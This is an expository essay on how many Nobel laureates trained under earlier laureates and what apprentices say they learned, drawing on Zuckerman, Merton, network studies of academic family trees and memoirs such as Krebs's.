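# Nobel Laureates Who Trained Under Nobel Laureates, and How Scientific Standards Pass from Master to Apprentice

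## Zuckerman's study and the ideas needed to read it

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the American sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported that about half of the scientists who had won a Nobel Prize for work done in the United States had earlier worked under another Nobel laureate, as students, assistants or postdoctoral researchers. In interviews, laureates said those years had given them a sense for important problems and a standard of work, more than any technique.

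The Nobel Prizes in science cover physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. Zuckerman's study excludes the memorial prize in economics, which Sweden's central bank founded in 1969. At most three people can share a prize, and the dead are not eligible, so only 313 scientists had won one by the time Zuckerman wrote her book. Most eminent scientists never win a Nobel. In *Social stratification in science*, Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg (2024) identified 2,112 Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, who were born from 1900 onwards and worked mainly in the UK. Only 82 of them, under 4 per cent, had won a Nobel or one of three other awards of comparable distinction.

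Scientists cannot apply for a Nobel Prize. Other scientists nominate them, and past laureates have the right to do so. Committees in Sweden then review the candidates, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the winners, except in medicine, where the Karolinska Institute does. A laureate with a gifted former student therefore has a motive and a formal means to help that student win.

### From a thesis on teamwork to *Scientific Elite*

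Zuckerman's research began as a study of collaboration, not of teachers and students. In *The Sociology of Science and the Garfield Effect*, Zuckerman (2018) recalls that as a doctoral student at Columbia University she set out to test the popular claim that "great men of science" make the major discoveries alone, while teams turn out routine work. She doubted it but had no way to identify major discoveries, so she took the ones that had won Nobel Prizes and studied how the winners worked. Her 1965 dissertation was titled *Nobel Laureates: Sociological Studies of Scientific Collaboration*.

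According to the archive record *Nobel laureates on scientific research project* (1964), Zuckerman asked each laureate to describe the events that led to the discovery and the parts other people had played in it. She also asked how collaborations began and ended, how the partners settled authorship, and how work between a senior scientist and a beginner differed from work between equals. Training under a master was thus one subject among several, which is mildly reassuring because the interviews were not set up to draw out praise for teachers. They varied considerably in length, with Melvin Calvin's transcript filling 12 pages and Walter Brattain's 54.

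Interviews with laureates were not easy to get. *Interviewing an Ultra-Elite* (Zuckerman, 1972) describes tactics for interviewing the "ultra-elite", Zuckerman's term for the thin top layer of a profession, where influence and prestige are greatest. One member of this group, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1963), replied to her request that he doubted an interview was a "constructive technique" for collecting scientifically useful information. He advised her to talk instead to Eugene Garfield, who was then building an index of scientific citations.

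*Scientific Elite* appeared twelve years after the dissertation and covers more ground. Its population is the 92 laureates who did their prize-winning research in the United States and won between 1907 and 1972, whatever their birthplace or citizenship. Enrico Fermi is excluded because he won for research he did in Italy before emigrating, though he can still appear as someone's master. Zuckerman assembled biographies and lists of publications for the whole group, and she had interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates living in the country at the time. Her 1967 article gives 55 instead of 56, and in 2018 she remembered having interviewed four-fifths of them. With either 55 or 56, the share is a little under three-quarters.

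Zuckerman's 1967 article compared the laureates with a matched sample of other scientists and found that the laureates published more and collaborated more at every stage of their careers. For her finding about masters, however, she started with the winners and worked backwards to their teachers. On its own, that finding doesn't show how many people trained under laureates but did not win a Nobel themselves.

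Robert Merton based the most famous article in the sociology of science, *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), on the same interviews with laureates, adding material from scientists' diaries, letters and biographies. It describes how credit goes to the better known of two scientists. Merton was Zuckerman's senior colleague at Columbia and later her husband, and had employed her as his research assistant. The historian Rossiter remarks in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science* (1993) that his documentation was mostly anecdotal, with numerous footnotes to Zuckerman's dissertation. Merton admitted in 1973, and again in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), that the paper "should have appeared under joint authorship".

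Merton's article and Zuckerman's book both quote laureates praising their masters, but the quotations come from the same set of tapes, so the two works are not independent evidence.

### Masters, apprentices and what might pass between them

In Zuckerman's terms, a master is a senior scientist, and an apprentice is anyone who trains under one, whether as a student, an assistant or a postdoctoral researcher. The longest chapter of *Scientific Elite* is about their relationship. An academic lineage is a chain of scientists in which each trained the next.

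Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Merton stressed that finding a problem is a different accomplishment from solving one, and a scientist can be superb at solving problems but poor at finding them. For example, a chemist may flawlessly measure a known quantity to one more decimal place and still have chosen a poor problem to work on.

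Standards of work are what a scientist demands of a result before believing it, publishing it or calling it important. They are easiest to see when someone applies them against their own interest, such as when a laureate scraps a paper that a journal would have accepted.

Some of this may be tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. A skilled cyclist, for example, can say very little about how she keeps her balance. If research taste is largely tacit, beginners can't learn it from a textbook and may need to watch someone use it on real problems. But if scientists can write most of it down, the years in the master's laboratory are harder to justify as training, and the laureates' careers need another explanation.

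### Cumulative advantage

Merton defined cumulative advantage as the processes through which the same scientists and institutions accumulate opportunities for research and then rewards for its results. Their initial advantage may be trained ability, position or resources. Each success gives them better means for the next, so the gap between them and less advantaged scientists and institutions widens until something checks it.

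Small differences matter because they compound. Suppose two equally able scientists face five career steps, and the one with the better first post is 1.2 times as likely as her rival to succeed at each step. She is then about two and a half times as likely to pass all five, since 1.2 to the fifth power is roughly 2.5.

The best-known form of the process concerns credit. Merton named it the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. It occurs mainly when a famous and an obscure scientist publish together or independently make the same discovery. Merton also repeated a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name was missing from a manuscript sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after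 learning who wrote it.

A pair of papers by the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby comes closer to a test. The two men shared the work equally, alternated the order of their names, and published the papers back to back in the same issue of a journal. Other scientists cited the first paper about 310 times and the second about 525 times. Lewontin's name came first on the second paper, and he was much better known than Hubby among population geneticists. Lewontin and Hubby took the difference as a clear case of the Matthew effect. The evidence is not quite that clear, because the first paper described a method and the second reported what the method had revealed about natural populations, which may have interested readers in that field more.

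Merton conceded in 1968 that the evidence on how often editors and referees favour famous names was "largely a matter of anecdote and heavily motivated gossip". Twenty-five years later, Rossiter wrote that citation studies had confirmed the wider claim that top scientists get more than their share of recognition.

Institutions accumulate advantages too, as Merton's article shows with figures from Zuckerman's research. Six universities (Harvard, Berkeley, Columbia, Princeton, Chicago and the California Institute of Technology) awarded 22 per cent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of the doctorates earned by future laureates. The twelve leading universities kept on their own faculties 70 per cent of the future laureates they had trained, against 28 per cent of their other doctoral graduates. They also recruited half of the laureates who had trained elsewhere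 and worked in a university, compared with 6 per cent of a sample of other doctorate holders.

The first figure would look the same whether the six universities taught better than the rest or admitted better students. It is therefore not enough to confirm Merton's conclusion that the leading universities spot exceptional talent early, though he may be right. Cumulative advantage cannot settle the question either, because it enlarges whatever edge a scientist starts with, whether that edge came from learning something from a master or from luck in a first job.

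### The forty-first chair

Winning a Nobel Prize is also an imperfect measure of scientific achievement. The French Academy limited itself early on to forty members, so Descartes, Molière, Rousseau, Flaubert and Proust never sat in it. Merton borrowed an old French joke and said they occupied the forty-first chair. He applied the same phrase to scientists who were as good as the Nobel winners but never received the prize. His list, drawn from an official publication of the Nobel Foundation, includes Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, whose experiments pointed to DNA as the material of heredity. Merton thought that the committees seldom honour poor work but unavoidably leave out good work, because the number of places is fixed however many scientists deserve one.

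The forty-first chair also applies to whole fields. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and Bukodi and colleagues note that the committees long passed over astrophysics and apparently still pass over the earth and marine sciences. Zuckerman acknowledged the limits of her own measure, telling a journalist in The Scientist's *But What About the Others?* that the Nobel had become "an exaggerated symbol of scientific excellence". The historian Elisabeth Crawford went further and argued that little besides a series of decisions in Sweden sets the laureates apart from other leading scientists.

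A count of laureate masters leaves out those in the forty-first chair. The chemist G. N. Lewis, for example, is on Merton's list of those who never won, but he is also among the masters whom laureates were proudest to have worked with. An apprenticeship with Lewis may have been as good as any, but it doesn't count as training under a laureate. Omissions among the apprentices could have the opposite effect. The proportion of winners with laureate masters would stay about right if these omissions were random, but it would be too high if laureates helped their own apprentices win ahead of equally good competitors.

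### Three explanations for one career

A hypothetical chemist, Clara, joins a laureate's laboratory at 24 and wins the prize herself at 50. She would add one to a count like Zuckerman's of laureates who trained under laureates, but the master could have been involved in her career in three quite different ways.

He may have trained her. In her first year he turned down two of her projects as safe and dull, and later he made her repeat an experiment twice before letting her publish it. If she would otherwise have spent her life on the safe projects, the training effect is the part of her success that his teaching and example caused.

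Clara may instead have already been exceptional when she arrived. The master picked her out of forty applicants, and she picked him because she could already tell whose laboratory was doing important work. Zuckerman called this mutual search "bilateral associative selection", as Bukodi and colleagues report. If Clara would have made the same discovery in an ordinary laboratory, her success is due to the selection effect, however many laureates her master's laboratory had produced.

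Sponsorship is help that raises an apprentice's rewards without improving her work. Clara's discovery may be no better than a rival's in another city. But her master nominates her and writes to people he knows in Stockholm, where the rival's old supervisor has no standing. Clara wins the prize, leaving her rival in the forty-first chair. Zuckerman gave many examples of laureates who nominated their protégés and then lobbied for them, often strenuously.

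All three can be true of Clara at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes across many careers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 in every thousand apprentices of laureates win a Nobel Prize, compared with 1 in every thousand other young scientists. The gap is 19. Suppose also that 12 of the 20 would have won wherever they had trained. Selection then accounts for 11 of the 19, which is the 12 minus the 1 in a thousand who win among other young scientists. The masters account for the remaining 8. If 3 of those 8 would have done equally good work elsewhere but missed the prize for lack of a patron, sponsorship accounts for 3 and training for 5. Even 5 may be too high, since a well-equipped laboratory can improve an apprentice's work even if her master teaches her nothing.

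A patient researcher can count the 20 and the 1, but not the 12, because those apprentices did train under laureates and nobody saw what they would have done elsewhere. Researchers can only estimate the 12 by comparing those apprentices with similar people who trained under someone else, and the estimate's reliability depends on how similar the two groups were.

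## How many laureates trained under laureates

In *Scientific Elite*, Zuckerman found that 48 of the 92 laureates (52 per cent) had trained under someone who also won a Nobel Prize. Nine years earlier, Merton had given a higher share, 34 of 55 American laureates (62 per cent), which he took from her 1967 article.

The 55 were living in the United States when Zuckerman did her interviews in the early 1960s, whereas some of the 92 had died by then and others had not yet won. The first Nobel Prizes were awarded in 1901, so the earliest American winners had trained when there were few or no laureates to train under. If all of the 55 belong among the 92, only 14 of the other 37, or 38 per cent, had a laureate master. This figure is rough because some of the 55 may have done their prize-winning research outside the United States. The 37 also include winners from the late 1960s, who had plenty of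 laureates to train under, so the early winners may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

*Social stratification in science* cites a third figure from Zuckerman's book, that ten laureate masters had together trained 30 of 71 American laureates. The 71 are presumably those of the 92 who grew up in the United States. This share, 42 per cent, does not conflict with the other two, because it counts only laureates trained by those ten masters. It does show that a few very productive laboratories account for much of Zuckerman's finding.

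Merton's 34 laureates had worked under 46 prizewinners, so some of them had at least two laureate masters. Merton says only that they had worked under these people "in some capacity, as young men", so a short stay may be enough to qualify. Kurlanda-Witek's *Nobel Family Tree* counts Enrico Fermi among the physicist Max Born's students because he spent several months in Born's group at Göttingen in 1923. According to Fermi's wife, he did not fit in there and left without the encouragement he had hoped for. Fermi is not one of Zuckerman's 92, but a count that treats a stay like his as equivalent to four years in a doctoral laboratory will be higher than one that doesn't.

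### Apprenticeships that came before the prize

Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, cite Zuckerman's 1967 article as showing that laureates who worked together had generally done so before either of them won. "Trained under a laureate" therefore often doesn't mean that a beginner joined the laboratory of a famous prizewinner.

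Kurlanda-Witek traces a lineage of seven laureates, some of whom trained the next before winning the prize themselves. Adolf von Baeyer (chemistry, 1905) supervised Emil Fischer (chemistry, 1902), who supervised Otto Warburg (medicine, 1931). Otto Meyerhof (medicine, 1922) was Warburg's assistant. Severo Ochoa (medicine, 1959) did postdoctoral research under Meyerhof, Arthur Kornberg (medicine, 1959) did the same under Ochoa, and Randy Schekman (medicine, 2013) was Kornberg's graduate student. Fischer, Meyerhof and Kornberg already had the prize when the next apprentice arrived. In the other three pairs neither person had won, and Fischer and Meyerhof went on to win before their masters did.

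An apprentice who arrived before the master won the prize cannot have chosen the master because of it, so the choice must have rested on the master's reputation among scientists or on luck. Honours may also pass from apprentice to master. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) reports that in economics the student won first in "a remarkable number of cases", and that having a laureate among one's students appears to help a professor win.

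It also means that the counts can rise years after the student wins. Craig Mello won the medicine prize in 2006, and Victor Ambros, one of his teachers, won it in 2024. The pair did not count as a laureate who had trained under a laureate until Ambros won.

### The missing base rate

Fifty-two per cent is the share of laureates who trained under a laureate. A young scientist choosing a laboratory would want to know how much more likely a laureate's apprentice is to win than other comparable scientists. Working that out also requires the base rate, which is the proportion of all comparable scientists, winners or not, who trained under a laureate.

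Suppose that 100 of 100,000 scientists win a Nobel Prize, and that 52 of the 100 trained under laureates. If 2 per cent of all the scientists trained under laureates, then 52 of those 2,000 win, or 2.6 per cent. Among the other 98,000 scientists, 48 win, or about 0.05 per cent. The laureate-trained scientists are about 53 times as likely to win.

Now assume that 30 per cent of the population trained under laureates. The 52 prizes belong to 30,000 people and the other 48 to 70,000. The chances are about 0.17 and 0.07 per cent, and the ratio drops to about 2.5. If *s* is the share of winners with laureate masters and *b* is the base rate, the general formula is

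ratio = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

Both base rates are assumptions, and no published count gives the real rate under Zuckerman's broad definition of training. Which assumption is closer depends on which scientists count as comparable. Among all holders of science doctorates, 2 per cent may be too high. Among physics students at Columbia when Isidor Rabi and Fermi were both there, 30 per cent would not be surprising. The narrower comparison is fairer because those students had all got into the same department, and it gives a much smaller advantage. Matched comparisons are therefore more useful than another count of winners.

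Even in the version with the 53-fold advantage, more than 97 per cent of the laureates' apprentices never win.

### Shuffling the prizes

Chariker and colleagues studied laureates and non-laureates together, using data from the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom. They downloaded the data in November 2015, kept the links between doctoral students and their advisers in the sciences, and took the largest group of people connected by those links. The group had 57,831 people, including 402 laureates.

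For each person, they counted the laureates in four groups of academic relatives. The first was all ancestors, meaning the adviser, the adviser's adviser and so on back to the earliest name in the tree. The second was all descendants, and the third was only students and students' students. The fourth was the "local family", everyone within three steps in any direction, which includes fellow students and the adviser's fellow students.

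Laureates did have more laureate relatives, but an ordinary significance test cannot say whether the difference could be chance. Such tests assume that each observation is independent, and academic families overlap heavily. The chemist Robert Woodward, for example, has 558 people in his local family, so his one prize raises the count for hundreds of others. Chariker and colleagues therefore built their own yardstick:

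1. They fitted a statistical model that predicted a person's number of laureate relatives from the size of the academic family and from whether the person was a laureate. The model gave a test statistic for the difference that being a laureate made.
2. They kept every person and every link in place, removed the Nobel labels, and dealt the labels out again at random.
3. They recounted everybody's laureate relatives in the shuffled network, fitted the model again and noted the new test statistic.
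4. They did this for 1,000 shuffled networks and worked out how often chance had produced a statistic at least as large as the real one.

The shuffled networks matched or exceeded the real one about 3 times in 1,000 for ancestors, and less than once in 1,000 for descendants, for students and their students, and for the local family.

So laureates are not scattered at random through the tree, which is unsurprising. The shuffle can assign a Nobel Prize to the fifteenth-century physician Michele Savonarola, or to a zoologist in a field that seldom wins one. Real prizes go to people who worked after 1900, in a few fields, and disproportionately at a few universities. Any of these facts would cluster the laureates together even if masters taught their apprentices nothing. Shuffling prizes only among people of the same field and generation would have been a stricter test, but the database made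 that difficult because the only dates it gave were the years of the Nobel Prizes.

The size of the difference is more informative than the p-values. The median laureate had two other laureates in the local family, and the median non-laureate had none. At least two laureates appeared in the local families of 205 of the 402 laureates (51 per cent), compared with 3,647 of the 57,429 non-laureates (6 per cent). Applying the previous section's calculation to these real shares shows that people with two or more laureates in the local family were about 15 times as likely to be laureates as people with fewer. But the local family includes a scientist's students and fellow students, so this ratio measures clustering in general rather than the benefit of having a laureate for a master.

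The data on ancestors come closer to answering that question, and the contrast in them is far weaker. Of the 57,831 people, 2,890 had no recorded ancestors, 37,608 had ancestors but no laureate among them, and 17,333, or 30 per cent, had at least one laureate ancestor. The median laureate had none, so at most half of laureates had a laureate ancestor. A person with a laureate ancestor was therefore at most 2.3 times as likely to be a laureate as a person without one. The 30 per cent happens to equal the higher assumption in the base-rate example, but it covers ancestors at any distance, so it cannot be used as the proportion of scientists who trained directly under a laureate.

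Direct links between laureates were less common than Zuckerman's 52 per cent might suggest. In this network, 260 of the 402 laureates had no laureate as either adviser or doctoral student. The other 142 formed 55 clusters of 2 to 10 people. Each cluster must contain at least one laureate who had no laureate adviser, so at most 87 of the 402, or 22 per cent, can have had one. Several differences could explain the gap between the two percentages. Zuckerman counted postdoctoral work and assistantships, studied only American prize-winning research, and knew more about each career than the volunteers did. If her broader definition of training explains most of the gap, many laureates met their laureate masters after the doctorate.

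After Chariker and colleagues added some links that volunteers had recorded since the download, one cluster at Cambridge joined 13 laureates over four generations, and one at Columbia joined 10 over three. Rabi, at the centre of the Columbia group, had six laureates among his students and their students, while Woodward had one among his 213. Arnold Sommerfeld, the German physicist who taught Werner Heisenberg and Hans Bethe, had 11 laureate descendants but, like G. N. Lewis, never won a Nobel Prize.

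### One tree for almost everyone

Tol (2023), in *The Nobel Family*, tried to trace the academic ancestry of every laureate, including those in economics. He placed 696 of the 727 laureates, or 96 per cent, in a single family tree. Hoel (2024), in *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*, reports that a later analysis in *Nature* got almost the same result, 702 of 736.

These numbers drew a lot of attention, but they are very little evidence about training because Tol's tree goes back so far. It extends 33 generations to Erasmus, and 668 laureates descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor of medicine in Basel who opposed the use of empirical evidence. The laureates probably did not learn his standards of work from their masters.

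Academic lineages, like family lineages, merge as they go back because there are too few people to fill every place with a different name. If every scholar had two advisers, a scientist's twelfth generation back would have 4,096 places, far more than there were scholars to fill them. Universities in the seventeenth century had few professors, and some of them trained students who trained many more. Tracing a modern scientist's advisers back a dozen generations is therefore likely to lead to the same small group of people, whether or not the scientist has won a prize.

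The network that Chariker and colleagues used allows a comparison with ordinary scientists. Its largest connected group included 85 per cent of the laureates, but also 71 per cent of everyone in the network. Savonarola, the fifteenth-century physician, had 13,620 academic descendants, of whom 73 were laureates. That is about 1 in 187, a lower rate than the 1 in 144 for the network as a whole.

Tol's method was a reasonable way to draw a tree, but it also made a single tree more likely. He added ancestors for each laureate until that person joined the main family, and stopped at four generations only where he could find no connection. A comparable tree for 727 scientists who never won would show how much of the 96 per cent is special to laureates. For economics alone, Tol's *Nobel begets Nobel* (2022) compares laureates with highly cited candidates who have not won.

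The counts of descendants have a similar weakness. Lord Rayleigh, who won the physics prize in 1904, has 228 laureate descendants, more than any other laureate. His student J. J. Thomson has 227, so Rayleigh's entire count consists of Thomson and his descendants. Most of them never met Rayleigh, and some won more than a century after he did.

More recent links are more informative. Tol found 360 professor-student pairs in which both people won. That doesn't mean 360 laureates had laureate teachers, because one person can appear in several pairs. Tol's data also show that 500 laureates, or 69 per cent, had at least one laureate somewhere in their academic ancestry. Of the others, 130 had laureate fellow students but no laureate professors, 66 had neither laureate ancestors nor laureate fellow students, and 31 were outside the main tree. Chariker and colleagues put the share with laureate ancestors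 at no more than half. Tol used later data, filled gaps by hand, and for earlier periods accepted teachers who were not formal doctoral advisers. These choices apparently account for the difference of about twenty percentage points.

### Gaps in the records

Both studies rely on the Academic Family Tree, which volunteers compile. The copy that Chariker and colleagues downloaded in 2015 had 114,949 entries for people. By the time of Tol's *Rise of the Kniesians* (2020), an earlier study of economists, the tree had almost 700,000. The study by Chariker and colleagues, the largest to compare laureates with non-laureates, therefore lacked most of the people now in the tree.

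The records of famous scientists were also incomplete. Chariker and colleagues found 47 Nobel winners in their files who were not marked as winners. After the download, volunteers added seven more links within the six largest clusters of laureates. If links between laureates were missing, links between obscure scientists and their teachers must have been missing far more often.

The effect on the comparison is hard to predict. Volunteers probably take more care to record a laureate's teachers than anyone else's, and Tol also searched theses, obituaries and biographies and wrote to individuals to complete the laureates' lines. That would exaggerate the difference between laureates and others. But an unknown scientist may appear in the tree only because someone listed all the students of a famous adviser, while equally unknown scientists from ordinary laboratories are left out. That would make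 laureate ancestors look more common among non-winners than they are, understating the difference.

The tree also includes links that it shouldn't. Tol mentions a lineage that connects the medieval philosopher William of Ockham to Jesus Christ. Even for recent scientists, the formal adviser may not have done the teaching. Some distinguished European professors never took a doctorate, and in some countries and periods a later qualification or a postdoctoral fellowship mattered more.

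### Disciplines and decades

The average laureate in Tol's tree has 4.6 laureate ancestors, but the fields differ a good deal.

| Field | Average laureate ancestors | Share from other fields | Average laureate descendants | Share in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 5.9 | 34% | 7.0 | 43% |
| Medicine | 4.9 | 59% | 2.6 | 22% |
| Physics | 4.7 | 21% | 6.2 | 29% |
| Economics | 1.0 | 6% | 0.8 | 0% |

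(Tol's text attributes the 43 per cent to medicine, but his table lists it under chemistry.) Chemistry's lead over physics in descendants is well within the margin of error, because a handful of very old lineages dominate both averages. The pattern for medicine is clearer, since more than half of the laureate ancestors of medicine laureates won in another field. The line from Baeyer to Schekman shows how this happens, moving from organic dyes through the chemistry of respiration and of DNA to transport inside cells. Little of Baeyer's subject matter can have been directly useful by then. Either the teachers in this line passed on something more general than knowledge of dyes, or medical research simply grew out of chemistry, so its laureates have chemists among their academic ancestors.

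Economics has the lowest figures, partly because its prize dates only from 1969, so hardly any early winner could have had a laureate teacher. The same pattern appears a generation or two later. Kurlanda-Witek traces a line from Kenneth Arrow, who won in 1972, to his doctoral student Eric Maskin, who won in 2007, and then to Maskin's students Michael Kremer and Abhijit Banerjee, who won in 2019.

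Tol concludes that Nobel Prizes are less concentrated in academic families than they used to be. His most striking evidence is that the number of laureate descendants per laureate has clearly fallen over time. Most of that fall could be because recent laureates' students have had less time to win. Rayleigh's line has had more than a century to produce winners, while the students of someone who won in 2015 may still be in their thirties.

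The proportion of laureates with neither a laureate professor nor a laureate fellow student has risen over roughly the last forty years. Tol takes this as a sign that the prize has opened up to outsiders. The figure has a milder form of the same problem, because a recent winner's fellow students can still win, and so can the professor, as Ambros did after Tol finished counting.

The share of laureates with no laureate among their academic ancestors is better evidence because it is based on their past training, although it too can fall when a teacher wins late. It was high at first because there were few earlier laureates, and it has stayed roughly level since about 1950. One would expect it to have kept falling as the number of past laureates grew, so its levelling off suggests that the concentration has weakened somewhat. Zuckerman's 52 per cent describes Americans who won by 1972 and may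 be too high for people starting their training now.

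## What former apprentices say they learned

The best-known evidence of what apprentices learned from laureates, which the counts cannot show, is a handful of remarks from Zuckerman's interviews. Merton printed them in 1968 without naming the speakers. Memoirs, speeches and recorded recollections give names and more detail. Most of the former apprentices say they learned much the same things from their masters, though some of the lessons conflict.

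### Choosing important problems

According to Merton, the laureates stressed "almost to a man" the importance of finding problems as well as solving them. They said that a sense of taste in choosing fundamental problems mattered most in their work, and they typically traced it to their years of training. One said that the leading chemist he trained under pushed him to look for important things instead of piling up detail or making a known result more accurate. Another described a European laboratory as his first real contact with first-rate minds at the height of their powers. He gained "a certain expansion of taste" and some self-confidence there, and learned that an unimportant experiment is at least as hard to do as an important one.

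A beginner can use that discovery to choose a problem. If a modest problem and an ambitious one both take two years, the modest one saves no time, and the beginner should choose by what the answer would be worth. But the laureate was talking about how hard an experiment is to do, not how likely it is to find anything. An ambitious experiment can go perfectly and still find nothing, and Zuckerman did not interview people whose careers had ended that way.

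Merton doesn't say how many laureates made each of these remarks. But only 34 of the 55 laureates had worked under a laureate, and Zuckerman interviewed 41, so at least seven of her interviewees had never had a laureate master, or about sixteen if the 41 were typical of the 55. Since nearly all of the 41 talked about taste, some of these people must have done so too. Scientists can apparently acquire research taste, or at least talk about having it, without a laureate master.

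The biochemist Hans Krebs (1967) thought that scientists learn from the great figures in science, not from books, how to pick problems that are both worthwhile and soluble. He discussed this in *Cómo se hace un Científico*, the Spanish translation of a talk he gave at Newcastle. Problems should be soluble because an important problem is little use to a beginner who has no hope of solving it. Krebs borrowed this requirement from Peter Medawar, who had called science the art of the soluble. On what makes a problem worthwhile, he quoted the biologist Paul Weiss, who wanted researchers to look for facts of strategic value instead of simply more facts. A fact has strategic value if it clears up a problem, improves the understanding of a phenomenon or connects things that nobody had connected before.

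Hans Krebs got little practice at choosing research problems during his own apprenticeship. He worked under Otto Warburg in Berlin from age 25 to 29, and the Royal College of Physicians' *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs* records that he spent most of that time on problems Warburg had set him, such as the biological function of copper and the metabolism of tumours. He must have learned what he did about choosing problems mainly by seeing which ones Warburg chose.

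A good problem can also come from someone other than the master. In the London Review of Books essay *True Science*, Max Perutz, who shared the 1962 chemistry prize, recalled that a cousin's husband, a biochemist, had told him haemoglobin was important. Perutz's "scientific father" was the physicist W. L. Bragg, who taught him a great deal and used his famous name to secure funds during the long years before Perutz solved the problem. A historian who knew only that Perutz had trained under a laureate and then won for his work on haemoglobin could easily credit Bragg with choosing the problem.

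### Confidence to attempt hard problems

Early in his career, one of Merton's laureates was offered the problem of analysing the composition of certain materials, using a method so well established that he could not fail. He chose instead a subject nobody knew anything about, where he would have to create everything himself, and he made one of his main contributions there.

Merton thought that masters encourage this kind of choice by example. A novice who watches an eminent scientist take on a hard problem and succeed, often after a long wait, learns that he too can aim high and still cope. Merton believed formal teaching could never show him this. The novice also learns to wait for important problems. The laureates distinguished the big, beautiful problems from the pedestrian work they did in the meantime, and they trusted themselves to recognise the next big one when it came.

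Warburg described a similar lesson from his own master, Emil Fischer. In a passage that Krebs quotes, Warburg wrote that a scientist must have the courage to attack the great unsolved problems of his time, and that solutions can usually be forced by doing countless experiments without much critical hesitation.

Krebs said that Warburg had shown him how to be ruthless in self-criticism. In his 1981 memoir, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs Quotes*, he wrote of distinguished teachers, "Above all, what they teach is high standards". He reasoned that people measure themselves by comparison, so mediocre people can seem impressive in undistinguished surroundings, while even very able people feel small among those who are better, which stops them from overrating themselves.

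A scientist can follow both lessons by taking on a daunting experiment with confidence and staying modest enough to distrust the result. Krebs called the feeling of being dwarfed a most useful one, but it had turned out well for him. Another beginner who feels dwarfed may never start. When Enrico Fermi came to Columbia, Isidor Rabi released one of his own students to become Fermi's assistant. The student was overjoyed, but he felt no more able to do physics at Fermi's level than to sing at the Metropolitan Opera.

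Merton described the laureates as people of exceptional ego strength, and he thought their self-assurance was partly inherent, partly a product of their training and partly a result of later success. Zuckerman met them after they had won, when all three had already shaped their confidence. A laureate who had been confident since school might still remember a famous laboratory as the place where he became so, because it was the first place where his confidence made any difference.

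### Judging a result, and leaving it unpublished

Michael Brown, who shared the 1985 medicine prize, made a revolutionary observation as a young research fellow. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mentorship* (2024), his mentor made him "jump through a million hoops" before accepting it, and encouraged him to design as many experiments as possible that might prove it wrong. Brown now tells beginners that if they train with a sloppy scientist, they will become sloppy scientists themselves.

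A story like this is more useful than general praise because it describes a procedure that another laboratory could copy. The mentor took a result that the apprentice wanted to believe and had him try to disprove it. It is less clear how to copy the most general lesson Krebs learned from Warburg, which was how to focus one's life on true values.

Some results aren't worth publishing even if they pass every check. Merton reports that laureates and other leading scientists often scrapped papers that journals would readily have printed, because the work fell short of their own standards or their colleagues'. His example is Seymour Benzer, a physicist who had moved into biology. Benzer recalled that Max Delbrück, a leader among the physicists who made that move, had saved him from going "down the biochemical drain". Delbrück wrote to Benzer's wife, asking her to tell Benzer to stop writing so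 many papers, and he did.

Neither man was a laureate when Merton printed the story. Delbrück won the medicine prize a year later, in 1969, and Benzer never won. The best-known anecdote about a master passing on a laureate's standards therefore concerns an apprentice in the forty-first chair. This lends some support to the testimony, because at least one person who never won the prize told the same kind of story. It also suggests that an apprentice can learn the lesson and do outstanding work without winning the prize.

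Merton had some independent evidence that restraint and recognition go together. The sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole had sorted physicists by how much they published and how often other scientists cited them. Those they called perfectionists published less than they might have, but their papers had considerable impact. According to Merton, the perfectionists received more recognition through awards than any other type, including physicists who published prolifically. This doesn't prove that holding papers back helps, because a physicist with one brilliant result doesn't need to publish much and would have received the awards anyway.

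Publishing less may also help partly through its effect on readers. Merton quotes a journal referee who wrote that if a certain physicist wrote fewer papers, more people would read them. Scientists who know that someone publishes only what matters read each paper more carefully and are likely to get more out of it. Delbrück's advice could have made Benzer's papers more influential even without improving his experiments.

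### Krebs's ancestors and his neighbours

When students asked Krebs how to win a Nobel Prize, he told them that it was partly luck and that they should ask instead how scientists achieve distinction. He answered that question by tracing his own academic lineage back through Warburg, Fischer and Baeyer to August Kekulé, Justus von Liebig, Joseph Gay-Lussac and Claude Berthollet, who was born in 1748. In every case, he said, master and apprentice had done research together for years, at what would now be the postgraduate or postdoctoral stage. He didn't count people who had only attended someone's lectures.

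Krebs cited other scientists' accounts of their teachers. Warburg wrote in 1964 that the most important event in a young scientist's career is personal contact with the great scientists of his time. For him it came in 1903, when Fischer accepted him as a collaborator, and he met Fischer almost daily for the next three years. Liebig said that the course of his life was decided when Gay-Lussac took him into his laboratory. Kekulé, speaking in 1890, remembered above all that Liebig had taught him to work hard. Liebig had warned him that a chemist must be ready to ruin his health, and for years Kekulé slept only four hours a night, sometimes three. Krebs agreed about hard work but thought this went too far.

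Krebs concluded that a distinguished master passes on attitudes more than knowledge, because many teachers can teach technical skills. The most important attitude was perhaps humility, which he saw as the source of self-criticism and of the effort to keep learning. He also valued the master's enthusiasm, which makes research feel like play and helps a scientist say no to committees and foreign trips.

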